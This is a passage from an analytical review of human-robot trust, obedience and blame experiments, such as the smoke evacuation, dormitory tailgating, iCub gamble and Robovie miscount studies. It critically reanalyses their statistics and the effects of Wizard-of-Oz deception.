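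The result shows that the robot strongly influenced the volunteers. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute, people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby emergency exit and head for the entrance they know. These volunteers passed over the entrance they knew and used the back exit, but the experiment had no group without a robot, so it could not measure how many would have done so anyway.

It is less clear that the volunteers over-trusted the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had come through, which was a good reason to avoid that way out. A robot built for emergencies might also have information about where the fire was, which an exit sign can't have. Getting lost on the way to a meeting room is some evidence against a robot's sense of direction, but it doesn't show that the robot would be wrong about a fire. The researchers varied what volunteers knew about the robot but didn't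 measure how safe the volunteers thought the other exit was.

The smaller follow-ups, which had at most 16 participants in total, come closer to passing the test. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway. Gizmodo reported that, of the six participants, two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit.

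The two who went into the dark room had much better reason to doubt the robot than anyone in the main experiment, because they could see no exit where it was pointing. The two who waited may have trusted the robot or simply not known what to do. If we count these four of the six participants as failing to leave safely, the confidence interval for the failure rate is 22 to 96 percent, so the follow-up shows that this can happen but very little about how often. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

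By contrast, participants in earlier computer-based studies, which had no realistic emergency, did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, according to the Georgia Tech Research Institute. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that real danger may make people more willing to rely on a faulty robot, perhaps because they want to hand over responsibility. That is possible, but the simulations also differed in other ways. Someone at a screen sees no smoke or physical robot, and has no researchers nearby whose plans they might upset.

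### A robot at the dormitory door

In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a hidden operator drove a small wheeled robot to the locked doors of two student dormitories at Harvard. As people approached, the robot said in a synthetic male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" The door closed too quickly for the robot to follow someone inside, so a person had to hold the door open or press the wheelchair button.

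Signs at every entrance discouraged residents from letting strangers follow them in, and less than a week before the study students had received an email about thieves who got in this way. In some trials, the robot asking to enter carried a box of cookies and the branding of "Robot Grub", an invented delivery company with its own website. In others, the plain robot was inside and asked to be let out.

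The table shows how often people helped, with exact confidence intervals calculated from the published counts.

| Who met the robot | What it asked | Helped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Plain robot, to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 4–46% |
| A group | Plain robot, to enter | 10 of 14 (71%) | 42–92% |
| One person | Food courier, to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 53–92% |
| A group | Food courier, to enter | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44–97% |
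| One person | Plain robot, to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 12–74% |

The clearest result is that the cookies made people much more willing to help, by giving the robot a plausible purpose. The intervals for individuals who met the plain robot and those who met the courier don't overlap. Participants who met the plain robot often said they couldn't tell what it was for, whereas nearly everyone who met the courier said it was delivering cookies.

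Groups also let the plain robot in more often than individuals did. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups suppressed their doubts, but part of the difference arises because only one person has to hold the door. If each person has a 19 percent chance of doing so, a pair will let the robot in 34 percent of the time, even if neither influences the other. The researchers also couldn't assign people to arrive alone or with friends, and those who arrive together may be in a different mood from those who arrive alone.

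Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as over-trust. That is too broad, because most students would readily admit a person with a delivery. The signs and the email did give residents a reason to refuse, so the people who admitted the plain robot come closest to over-trusting it. But 13 of the 16 individuals didn't admit it. One backed away and used another door, and another ran to fetch the security guard.

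In 15 of the 72 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that participants may have assumed somebody else would deal with the danger.

The interview questions may explain why people who mentioned a bomb were more likely to have helped. The researchers asked helpers what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they hadn't helped, so helpers had more encouragement to list worries such as a bomb. The count also includes people who mentioned a bomb only in the interview, some of whom may not have thought of it until a researcher asked what could have gone wrong. The difference between those who mentioned a bomb and those who didn't was also not statistically significant (p = 0.078).

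Booth and colleagues left it unclear whether a person controlled the robot, then asked participants what they had believed. Those who thought someone was operating it were more likely to talk to it (23 of 38) than those who thought it worked by itself (16 of 49). This fits the finding by Shechtman and Horowitz that people say more to a partner they believe is human. Talking to the robot could also have led to the belief, since someone who gets a fitting answer may conclude that a person is listening. Belief in an operator didn't detectably affect whether people opened the door.

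### Private questions and a gamble

Aroyo and colleagues (2018) tested whether a robot could collect information, win trust and then exploit it, as in a confidence trick. Aroyo's doctoral thesis, *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering*, gives the fullest account. Sixty-one Italian adults took part in a treasure hunt in a room with iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot.

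Before the hunt, iCub made small talk that included the kind of questions websites use to reset passwords. It asked for participants' birth dates, the names of their siblings, pets and bosses, and their Facebook usernames. An experimenter controlled the timing of the scripted lines. About 92 percent of participants answered every question, and they rated the questions unintrusive (2.4 on a scale up to 7).

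Participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50. A program ran the robot for this part, so it wasn't strictly a Wizard-of-Oz experiment. Touching iCub's chest produced a hint, which was always correct. People nearly always searched where it pointed. If they didn't find the egg there, they increasingly came back for another hint instead of trying elsewhere, and by the fifth egg everyone did.

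The participants had tested the robot's hints several times and found them accurate, so relying on them more was good judgement.

Thirty-seven people found all five eggs. The robot then offered them a gamble they hadn't heard about. They would get three minutes added to their remaining time to look for a sixth egg. If they found it, they would double their money, and if they failed, they would lose it all. The robot ended by saying, "I think you should give it a try!" All 37 accepted (95 percent interval 91 to 100 percent), many before the robot had finished speaking. Sixteen found the sixth egg.

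Aroyo interprets this as the exploitation of trust, but the bet wasn't a bad one. Gambling for €15 has a higher expected payoff than keeping €7.50 if the chance of winning is above one half. The participants won 43 percent of the time, with an interval of roughly 27 to 60 percent, so on average they gave up about one euro for another round of a game that many had enjoyed. They had also just found five eggs in a row, which was a fair reason to expect a sixth.

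Nobody received the offer without the robot's encouragement, so the experiment can't show how many people would have gambled anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, 62 percent said iCub had influenced their decision and 24 percent said it hadn't, but people are often poor judges of what influenced them. Everyone eventually received €15.

The private questions are better evidence of over-trust, since a pet's name can help a thief break into an account. But participants had signed a form promising that the researchers would keep their data confidential, which gave them a reason to trust the institute. Many might also have answered a person just as readily, since participants rated the likelihood that they would have given a person the same content at 6.6 out of 7.

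### Improper and tedious orders

Aroyo's thesis also describes an experiment in Japan with an android built to look exactly like Hiroshi Ishiguro, a well-known robotics professor. A hidden experimenter chose its lines. Sixteen participants, who thought they were assessing its ability to teach, received increasingly odd requests.

The android began by asking them to sit down and pour some water. It later asked for 30 push-ups, another professor's deck of cards, and a selfie, although signs on the walls prohibited photographs. It then sent them behind a curtain that the experimenter had told them was off limits because it could be dangerous. There it asked them to log in to a computer, delete recordings of the session and shred a folder marked "Confidential Information". If they hesitated, the android repeated the request up to twice.

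Aroyo scored obedience from 0 to 100 percent, with full marks for obeying at once and fewer if the android had to insist. The average was 90 percent for requests that participants generally considered acceptable and 75 percent for the seven they considered inappropriate. When he classified requests by each person's own view instead, the averages were 89 and 82 percent, and the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.18). He concludes that people obeyed both kinds of request equally. With 15 people in that analysis, a fairer conclusion is that they often obeyed requests they considered inappropriate, but may have been somewhat less willing to obey them than acceptable ones.

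This is a clearer case of over-trust than the smoke experiment. The participants knew the rules and who had set them, and had no reason to think a teaching robot could overrule the experimenter. Their ratings of the robot's integrity fell during the session, which suggests they noticed something was wrong. Some said they could blame the robot if anything bad happened.

But the android looked like Ishiguro, a famous professor. Aroyo suggests that Ishiguro's authority may have played a major part, and proposes repeating the experiment with a robot that doesn't look like anyone in particular. A version with a human teacher would be just as useful. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether participants obeyed because of the robot, the professor or the university that had put them alone in a room with the robot.

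Cormier and colleagues (2013) studied obedience to a robot that gave tedious orders. Aroyo reports that Geiskkovitch and colleagues later had a robot play a strict experimenter, who pressed people to continue a dull task when they complained and wanted to stop. Aroyo notes that this robot had the human experimenter's support. People who continue in these conditions are obeying the robot, but they need not trust it much. A participant can think the robot is talking nonsense and still finish the task because they agreed to take part.

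### Changing an answer after a machine disagrees

Other experiments test whether people will change their minds without being given orders. In *Trust as indicator of robot functional and social acceptance* (Gaudiello, Zibetti and colleagues, 2015), 56 French-speaking adults sat in front of the robot iCub while an operator controlled it from behind a partition. An experimenter asked the participant a question, asked the robot the same question, and then asked whether the participant wanted to change their answer.

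Some questions were "functional", such as which of two objects was heavier or which of two sounds was higher. Others were "social", such as whether a swimming cap or a pair of flip-flops was more suitable for a swimming pool. The robot contradicted the participant on every functional question unless the right answer was obvious.

People changed their answers more often on functional questions than on social ones. The few who deferred to the robot on social questions deferred less on functional ones, so trust in a machine's measurements doesn't seem to be a first step towards trust in its social judgment. Neither how much people liked to be in control nor whether they had imagined cooperating or competing with the robot beforehand made a detectable difference.

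It was reasonable for participants to defer to the robot about weights, since they could hardly tell the objects apart and might well suppose that its sensors could. They had less reason to think it knew more than they did about swimming pools, and were less inclined to defer. Without a comparison group that the experimenter simply asked to think again, it is hard to know how many changes were due to the robot, because being asked "are you sure?" can be enough to make someone doubt a close call.

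People can't check their answers to moral questions against a measurement. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. One group answered alone. Another joined a video call with six actors. On most of the dilemmas, all six actors gave the same unusual answer, four before the participant's turn and two after. Two more groups heard an "autonomous AI system", which was really a hidden operator playing recordings of a robotic voice. One of these groups heard only an answer to each dilemma, while the other also heard a sentence or two of philosophical justification.

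Venerina and colleagues report that the AI that gave reasons influenced people about as much as the six humans did, and that the AI that gave none had significantly less influence (d of about 0.8 in both comparisons). Participants who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI. One called it "simply a soulless machine", and others assumed that its developers hadn't finished training it.

The measure makes these results hard to interpret. It is the distance between people's answers and a set of "predicted" answers, and a lower score is supposed to mean more conformity. But the paper also states that the predicted answers came from the group who answered alone, in which case a low score would mean that people had ignored the pressure. The results make sense only if the predicted answers were really the scripted ones. The interviews fit that reading, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

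The difference between public and private answers is easier to interpret. Participants gave each answer aloud and also wrote one on a form. In the group with six actors, 56 percent of the spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6 percent for the AI that gave reasons and 0.8 percent for the AI that gave none. People went along with other humans aloud while disagreeing on paper, but rarely did this with the AI.

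Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons changed people's minds. They may have, but the human actors gave no reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the same arguments would have worked at least as well coming from a person. Also, changing one's mind because of a good argument isn't over-trust, whoever makes the argument.

### Refusing a free cookie

People don't always do what a robot suggests. In *Too good to be true*, Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck (2024) put a small humanoid robot on a table at a New Zealand university, where it called out to passers-by and offered them a leftover cookie. In some trials it also offered two dollars for eating it. The operator sat several metres away with his back turned, looking like a student at work. In other trials, a young man made the same offers instead of the robot.

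The acceptance rates in this table come from the published sample sizes and statistical model.

| Offer | From the robot | From the man |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie | 34 of 56 (61%) | 35 of 54 (65%) |
| Cookie and $2 | 18 of 60 (30%) | 13 of 54 (24%) |

Adding money to the offer halved the robot's success. Lebrun and colleagues explain that people imagine a hidden catch when an offer is unusually generous without a stated reason. For example, if a stranger offers to pay someone to eat a cookie, that person may suspect that the cookie has been tampered with. Participants seem to have reasoned in much the same way about the robot, even though it had just claimed to have been "having food with my friends".

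This fits the result at the dormitory door. Far more people helped the Harvard robot when it was making a delivery, which gave it an understandable purpose. The New Zealand robot's purpose was harder to understand when its offer came with two unexplained dollars, and far fewer people accepted. In both places, people seem to have considered the robot's purpose rather than trusting it blindly.

The cookie experiment is also one of the few in which a person made the same request as the robot. It found no significant difference between them, but the samples were too small to rule out a real difference of up to about 20 percentage points in either direction. A separate group of 466 people only read about the offers and looked at a photograph. They were about twice as likely to say they would accept a plain cookie from the robot as from the man (53 against 26 percent). As in the disclosure studies,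 what people imagined doing with a machine poorly predicted what others did when they met one.

### Other reasons to comply

Trust in the experimenters probably explains much of the compliance. Everyone who followed the robot through the smoke or accepted iCub's gamble had volunteered for a study. The people at the dormitory door and the cookie table had not, and their rates of compliance ranged from 19 to 80 percent when the robot asked to enter or offered a gift. The requests differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. But volunteers know that a university is unlikely to put them in real danger. One of Aroyo's participants said that "the robot behaves ethically, because someone ethical programmed it".

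The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists similar explanations that Robinette's team considered. The volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. The researchers had told them the experiment was a test of the robot's ability to guide people to a room, so following it must have looked like part of the task.

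The team also suggested politeness as an explanation. In Venerina's results, people seldom hid their disagreement with a machine, which gives some reason to doubt that they feel much need to be polite to one. They might still not want to spoil a researcher's demonstration by walking the other way.

Curiosity clearly influenced the students at Harvard. Many asked the robot to repeat itself so they could film it, and one admitted she had let it in only to share the video on Snapchat. Curiosity is a weaker explanation for participants' behavior in the smoke experiment, because they had already spent time with the robot.

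Time pressure could explain why people followed a robot in an apparent fire without weighing up its record. It can't explain compliance in general, because participants in the iCub experiment had as long as they liked to decide about the gamble and all accepted. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used a virtual maze in which people chose whether to take a robot's guidance or find their own way. The maze gave people an explicit alternative to following the robot, which a test for over-trust needs, but it wasn't a convincing emergency.

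The largest gap in the smoke experiment is that it had no human guide. It fills one cell of the frame-and-operator table, with a machine frame and a human operator. It therefore doesn't show that people trust robot rescuers more than humans, as the Christian Science Monitor's headline implied. People might be just as willing to follow a person in a fire warden's vest who had got lost ten minutes earlier. To find out, researchers would need to have a person make the same mistakes and point to the same exit.

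The closest thing to a human baseline for the dormitory study is a 1999 government test that Booth and colleagues cite. Undercover agents tried to follow airport employees into restricted areas and succeeded in 71 of 75 attempts. The settings differ, and the agents may have been better than the robot at looking as if they belonged, but the result doesn't support the idea that people are especially careless with robots.

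Other people may also weaken a robot's influence. Volunteers in the smoke experiment had no crowd to follow. Nayyar (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, reports that in earlier simulations people often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to follow the robot against the crowd if it explained itself. Giving a reason also made a difference with the cookies and the moral dilemmas.

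Designers have nevertheless begun to act on the smoke experiment. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) cites over-trust as one reason to build robots that keep out of people's way in an evacuation instead of leading it. That may be wise, since a malfunctioning guide could do great harm. But people in a real fire often have to choose between a robot, another frightened person and no guide, and none of these experiments compared all three.

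## Whom people blame when a perceived machine does wrong

Someone who loses money because of a robot's error could blame the robot, the people who built it, the people who put it in charge, or nobody. Participants in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment don't know the robot has a hidden operator, so their answers show how people assign blame when they are unaware of one of the people most responsible.

### Robovie's false count

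Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) staged a minor injustice for their study *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* Each of 40 undergraduates spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot from the Japanese research institute ATR. A researcher in another room controlled the robot's speech and movements.

The team later published the full script in *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013). Robovie shook hands, talked about a bonsai tree and asked the student to move a ball out of its way. When the experimenter corrected Robovie about where the trees came from, it disagreed, and the experimenter conceded that it had remembered correctly. Robovie then complimented the student's shoes and apologised for making a joke about them.

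Next came a scavenger hunt. To win $20, the student had to spot at least seven items from a list of 20 within two minutes, calling each one out so that Robovie could keep count. The researchers had made the game easy enough for everyone to find more than seven, but Robovie always announced that the student had found only five.

The experimenter had left the room, so the student could argue only with the robot. If the student objected, Robovie gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that." If asked which items it had counted, it said it had tracked only the number. A second experimenter came in when the argument ended or became repetitive, or when the student was silent for ten seconds or shouted in anger.

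The University of Washington, where the experiment took place, reported that most students argued. Some accused Robovie of lying or cheating, and the researchers coded these accusations separately from milder objections such as "I got eleven."

### What the students said about blame

In a 50-minute interview afterwards, students rated how responsible Robovie was on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (entirely), and then how accountable it was. They also rated the responsibility and accountability of a human who caused the same harm and of a vending machine that failed to give change.

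The interviewer used an example to explain the difference between "responsible" and "accountable", and one student's answer shows why this was useful. The student rated an imagined human scorekeeper only 3 or 4 for responsibility, partly because keeping score wasn't the person's job, but 6 or 7 for accountability, because "you should have been listening to me".

Of the 40 students, 26 (65 percent, with an exact 95 percent confidence interval of 48 to 79 percent) held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. Even a 2 on the scale counts as some accountability. On average, students held Robovie less accountable than a human but more accountable than a vending machine.

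Students who blamed Robovie often pointed to its power over the result. One gave it a 6 or 7 because "he holds in his hands my twenty dollars". Others made excuses for it. One said they didn't know what it was programmed to do, and another wondered whether "maybe I wasn't talking loud enough".

Some students blamed Robovie without thinking it was conscious. Ackerman's *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots* reports that half of them considered it conscious and only about 30 percent thought it had emotions. If 65 percent held it accountable, at least 15 percent, or six students, must have done so without considering it conscious.

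Many participants also kept a good opinion of Robovie. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that 63 percent thought they could generally trust the robot, although its miscount had just denied them $20, and that 78 percent would forgive it if it upset them. They may have seen the miscount as an isolated mistake.

### Why the ranking is less clear than it looks

The script may have suggested the idea of responsibility to students. When they objected, Robovie could tell them, "I am responsible for making this judgment." If they asked for the experimenter, it could insist that it was "the one responsible". Minutes later, an interviewer asked how responsible Robovie was, and some students may have believed what it had told them. Testing a second version of the script, in which Robovie said that its programmers had set the rules, would show how much its claims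 affected students' answers.

The students had also just lost a real $20 because of Robovie, whereas they only imagined the losses caused by the human and the vending machine. Anger about the money could have raised Robovie's ratings, making its gap from the vending machine look larger than it was and its gap from the human look smaller. Losing change to a vending machine is also a smaller harm than losing a $20 prize.

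Students had no scale for rating Robovie's programmers or the experimenters, so a student could give the robot a 5 and still think the university deserved a 7. The experiment shows that many people are willing to blame a robot, but not that they blame it instead of the people behind it.

### Blaming a robot for one's own actions

The students in the Robovie experiment were the victims of the robot's wrongdoing, but in the "Wicked Professor" experiment the android copy of Hiroshi Ishiguro told participants to do wrong themselves, for example by shredding a confidential folder. Aroyo concludes that most participants knew the requests were wrong, obeyed anyway, and held the robot morally responsible.

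People who have just broken a rule have a reason to blame whoever told them to do it. Participants who blamed the android were also excusing themselves, unlike the students who blamed Robovie for how it had treated them. To separate the blame from the excuse, researchers could show the session to onlookers, who would have nothing to excuse, and ask them to divide responsibility between the android and the person who obeyed it.

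The android resembled a real professor, so participants may have judged it as they would judge a professor who abused his position. This makes the blame as hard to interpret as the obedience.

### Stories about a runaway train

Researchers can stage a small harm, such as cheating a student out of $20, but to study serious harm, such as a fatal accident, they ask people to judge a story.

*Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016) used a version of the trolley problem. A train carrying four miners has lost its brakes and will hit a wall. Switching it to a side track would save the four but kill one miner working there. In the first experiment, 633 people read that a repairman, a robot or a stationary AI system had to decide, and saw drawings of the scene. The researchers varied whether the train was switched and whether the robot looked mechanical or humanoid.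 Participants then rated on a slider how much blame the decision deserved.

In earlier studies, people blamed a human more for switching the train than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot more for doing nothing. Across three new studies, Malle and colleagues found this reversal only when the robot looked mechanical. People judged the humanoid robot more as they would a human.

This gives some reason to think that the students in the Robovie study would have judged a plain scoring machine differently for the same miscount. But blame means something different in the two cases, because Robovie was plainly wrong, whereas either decision about the train is defensible. Someone who blames the robot in the mine may only mean that they would have chosen differently.

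The reversal is also fragile. Malle and colleagues note that it can disappear when the story's wording draws attention to the victim, for example by describing the choice as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner". It may therefore not hold after a real accident, when people learn about the victim and may see photographs.

### A robot that confesses

In *People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots*, Lee, Ruijten and colleagues (2021) had a small NAO robot tell participants that it had been inspecting the rails in a mine and had not flipped the switch, so four miners had died. It told half the participants this flatly. With the other half, it looked down, its eyes glowed blue, and it said it felt guilty and ashamed.

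In the first two studies, 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched the robot on video. The third was the only Wizard-of-Oz experiment. In it, 106 Dutch participants each sat alone with the robot while experimenters controlled it from another room.

The table gives the average ratings from the video studies, where 1 meant no blame or punishment and 7 meant the maximum.

| Group and question | Blame | Punishment |
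|---|---|---|
| Americans, for not flipping the switch | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Americans, for the miners' deaths | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch, for not flipping the switch | 2.84 | 2.00 |
| Dutch, for the miners' deaths | 2.59 | 2.18 |

Average punishment was never higher than average blame, although the paper's title suggests that people punish robots without blaming them. The title's claim rests on statistical models. In the main analyses of both video studies, people's views of the robot's mind predicted their ratings of punishment but not of blame, which can happen even when people assign less punishment than blame.

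Lee and colleagues also suggest that people punish a robot because it seems unable to feel, but their own figures mostly point the other way. In the American study, participants who thought the robot was more able to feel gave it more punishment, after the researchers took account of what participants would have done with the switch.

The Dutch video study is more complicated, because the link between feeling and punishment depended on how well people thought the robot could think and plan. If A is that rating out of 7, one of the published models gives

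slope of punishment on perceived feeling = 1.93 − 0.36A

The slope stays positive until A reaches about 5.4. A averaged 5.0 for the emotional robot and 3.9 for the other, so for a typical participant, more perceived feeling went with more punishment.

Lee and colleagues report that people in the laboratory were unwilling to blame or punish the robot, but their models show only that people's views of the robot's mind didn't predict their ratings of blame and punishment. That could also happen if everyone had blamed the robot heavily. People whose anger or disgust rose during the session did tend to assign more blame and punishment (correlations of 0.26 to 0.40).

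The laboratory and video groups are hard to compare because they differed in whether they would have flipped the switch themselves, as well as in where they met the robot. About two-thirds of the laboratory group would have flipped it, compared with a quarter of the Dutch people who watched the video.

Meeting NAO in person also didn't make the harm real, since nobody had died and participants had little reason to believe that a small talking robot had ever inspected a coal mine. Robovie took money from the person judging it and denied having made a mistake, while NAO admitted to a hard choice and sometimes apologised. People would probably not blame the two robots equally.

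### Whether blame moves away from people

If people blame a machine, they may blame its makers or users less. Time magazine raised this worry about the Robovie experiment, arguing that if robots are to blame, "then, essentially, nobody is to blame". The philosopher Markus Kneer likewise warns that blame may shift from owners, users and designers to AI systems.

Philosophers call a related problem the "responsibility gap". As machines make more decisions on their own, it becomes harder to say who should answer for the results. Lee and colleagues also describe a "retribution gap", in which victims want someone punished but there is no suitable person or machine to punish.

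Lee and colleagues mention an earlier trolley experiment in which participants blamed a robot, its designer and its owner when the robot diverted the train. When the robot did nothing, participants were less consistent about whom they blamed. This suggests that people can blame a machine and its makers together, so a high blame rating for the machine doesn't by itself mean that they hold no one else responsible.

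To find out whether blame shifts from the developer to the machine, researchers need to measure how much people blame the developer when they see the system as a tool and when they see it as an independent agent. In an invented example, if people rate the developer's blame at 6 out of 7 in the first case and 4 in the second, the developer has escaped some blame. If the rating is 6 both times, people have blamed the machine without blaming the developer any less.

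The same design would work for a current AI assistant that follows a user's vague instruction and deletes the wrong files. Participants would need to rate the blame of the assistant, the user and the developer separately, because dividing 100 points among the three would force participants to blame one less whenever they blamed another more.

### Whether people feel answerable to a machine

People can also be accountable to a machine. *Honesty in the Digital Age* (Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal, 2022) tested whether people are less honest when they report to a machine. Participants tossed coins in private and earned money according to the results they reported.

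Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied about a private coin toss, but cheating shows up in the average. If half of all tosses win and people report a fraction c of their losing tosses as wins, the share of reported wins is

s = 0.5 + 0.5c, so c = 2s − 1

For example, a group that reports 54 percent wins lied about roughly 8 percent of its losing tosses, and a group that reports 62 percent lied about roughly 24 percent.

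Cohn and colleagues found that people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. Giving the machine human features made no difference. Participants were especially reluctant to report unlikely runs of luck to a person, which suggests they cared about looking honest. In a second experiment, people inclined to cheat preferred to report to a machine.

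This fits the clinical interviews with Ellie, in which people worried less about being judged when they thought no human was listening. Feeling less judged may make people more honest about an embarrassing symptom but less honest about money, because lying about a symptom gains them little except a better impression, whereas lying about money pays them. Designers who want candour therefore can't assume that removing the human will produce it.

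The experiments didn't use a hidden human to play the machine, so they don't isolate the effect of belief as a Wizard-of-Oz version could.

In another experiment, on how people behave while lying, Aroyo compared people's behaviour when a human or the robot iCub questioned them, and found slight differences. The robot detected lies with 75 percent accuracy. Someone may look just as nervous in front of a robot and still be more willing to lie to it.

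### The person behind the robot

In these experiments, blame means the responsibility participants assign to someone or something. Actual responsibility depends on who chose the act, what they knew and whether they could have done otherwise. Assigned and actual responsibility may differ for an ordinary machine because people misunderstand how it works, but in a Wizard-of-Oz experiment they differ because the researchers have hidden a person who helped cause the harm.

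One student thought Robovie had free will because "he chose to fail me", adding, "It wasn't like someone told him to do that." In fact, the researchers had decided on the false count before the student arrived, and their colleague in the other room delivered it through the robot. The students who accused Robovie of lying were closer to the truth than those who suspected a fault or blamed their own quiet voices, because the false count was deliberate, though the people responsible for it were out of sight.

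The students' ratings are useful evidence of how people judge a robot they believe is acting by itself, but not of who ought to answer for what a robot does. Yet the University of Washington reports that Kahn's team wanted the laws of armed conflict to take account of the moral accountability of robot soldiers. The experiment may help to predict whom the public would blame after a robot killed civilians. But if a court had used the students' ratings to decide who was responsible for the missing $20, it would have shifted some of the blame from the researchers to the robot.

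Another experiment with Robovie suggests that knowing about an operator changes how people judge the robot. Gary (2014), in *Adults' Attributions of Psychological Agency, Credit, and Fairness to a Humanoid Social Robot*, showed 80 adults a video of Robovie and a person working on a task. Gary told half of them that the robot generated its own behaviour and the rest that someone controlled it remotely. People saw more of a mind in the supposedly independent robot, and this difference statistically explained why they gave it more credit for its ideas.

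Credit for a good idea differs from blame for a false count, and nobody in Gary's study had lost money. Still, the students would probably have blamed Robovie less if they had known about its operator. Kahn and colleagues could have tested this. At the end of the interview, the experimenter revealed that a person had been controlling Robovie and asked whether the student was surprised, but the coding sheet has no second rating of blame after that question. A second rating would have shown how much blame the students shifted from the robot to the researchers, including the experimenter interviewing them.

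## How well the deception works and what it does to the results

None of the volunteers who typed to Kelley's calendar program in the early 1980s seriously doubted that a computer was answering. Participants in later studies have been harder to fool. Both their doubts and the habits of the person playing the machine can hide a real effect.

### How many people believe the cover story

After the last session with Joanna, the scheduling assistant, Ferland and colleagues told participants that a hidden person had operated it and asked whether they had suspected this. Only 11 of the 33 said they never had. The researchers still call the deception largely successful, because most participants could name only a few exchanges over the four sessions that had made them wonder.

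Both statements can be true. Someone who briefly wonders whether a person is helping the machine, then carries on as before, has still mostly believed the story. But the interview was too informal to distinguish a passing doubt from a firm conviction. It also took place after the debriefing, which may have inflated the number of doubters.

Suspicion doesn't seem to explain why people confided in Joanna. The published totals imply that the 22 participants who suspected a human disclosed somewhat less, on average, than the 11 who didn't, although the groups are too small to show a real difference. Participants told the researchers when their suspicion began, so a better test would have counted only what each person disclosed before becoming suspicious.

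In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) had 179 participants each hold 12 typed conversations with a supposed customer service chatbot, then measured on a four-point scale whether they had suspected a human. Of the participants, 44 percent said they had no idea a human was involved, 30 percent had a slight suspicion but still leaned towards a chatbot, 21 percent strongly suspected a human, and 5 percent were certain. So 26 percent doubted the story, or 56 percent if a slight suspicion counts.

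Participants who saw through the deception mentioned slow or uneven replies, spelling mistakes, emojis, sarcasm and empathy. A few had learned the secret from a wizard by accident. The eight wizards were students who recruited participants from their own social networks, which probably made the deception harder to maintain.

Response time can also reveal that a supposed human is a machine. Elson, Derrick and Merino (2021), in *An Empirical Study Exploring Difference in Trust*, told 48 students that a human survival expert would help them rank salvaged items, much as in Shechtman and Horowitz's experiment. The replies came from a chatbot, and 34 of them concluded that they were talking to one. Some thought it replied too fast or needed exact wording, and one doubted that a real person would be answering "at 7:30 on a Sunday night".

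### How disbelief shrinks an effect

Suppose that a share m of the people told "machine" think they are talking to a human, and a share h of those told "human" think they are talking to a machine. Suppose also that behaviour depends only on belief, and that doubters are otherwise like everyone else. Let A be the average result for people who believe their partner is human, and B the average for those who believe it is a machine. Then

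average of those told "human" = (1 − h)A + hB

average of those told "machine" = (1 − m)B + mA

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

observed difference = (1 − m − h)(A − B)

If one group is told it is talking to a machine and the other is told it is talking to a human, but 20 percent of each group believes the opposite, the observed difference between the groups is only 0.6 times the true effect of belief. A true d of 0.5 then shows up as about 0.3. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect, a researcher needs about 175 people in each group instead of about 64, nearly three times as many. If the proportions of disbelievers in the two groups add up to 1, the difference disappears.

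Aharoni and Fridlund's mock job interview shows how much can depend on these assumptions. The students' average belief ratings were 0.90 for the computer label and 0.35 for the human one. If we treat these as shares of believers, the shares who disbelieved the label are 0.10 (m) and 0.65 (h), and the observed difference is a quarter of the true one. The difference in smiling, d = 0.69, would imply a true effect of about 2.8, which is too large to be credible.

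At least one assumption must therefore be wrong. The ratings may not translate into shares, or students may have reacted to a label they didn't believe. Chance may also have exaggerated the difference in smiling.

### Why dropping the doubters can mislead

Researchers often drop everyone who fails the manipulation check, as they did with Ellie. This keeps those participants from diluting the measured effect, but it also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, because people who doubt a cover story may differ from those who accept it.

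In an invented example, labeling a partner as human or machine has no effect on ratings. Each label is given to a group of 100 people. Half of each group are trusting and rate any partner 6 out of 10, while the other half are wary and give a 4. Everyone who is told the partner is a machine believes it. Among those told the partner is human, all of the trusting people believe it, but half of the wary ones don't.

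Both groups average 5. Once the researcher drops the 25 doubters, the human group has 50 trusting and 25 wary people, and its average rises to 5.33. The human label now seems to raise ratings by a third of a point.

Grouping people by what they believe, rather than by what the researchers told them, creates a stronger form of the same problem. In the survival experiment, the 14 students who thought their partner was human trusted it more after the second round than the 34 who didn't (d = 0.85). But a trusting person is more likely both to accept a cover story and to rate a partner highly. And a student whose questions the chatbot misunderstood had reason to doubt both that it was human and that its advice was good. Elson and colleagues acknowledge that a third variable could explain the difference.

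It is safer to compare everyone according to what the researchers told them than to drop the people who failed the check. The report should still include how many failed in each group. If m and h are the proportions who failed among those told they were talking to a machine and a human, respectively, dividing the observed difference by (1 − m − h) gives an estimate of the effect of belief. This works only if the check measures belief accurately and the label has no effect on people who disbelieve it.

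### A robot that revealed its wizard

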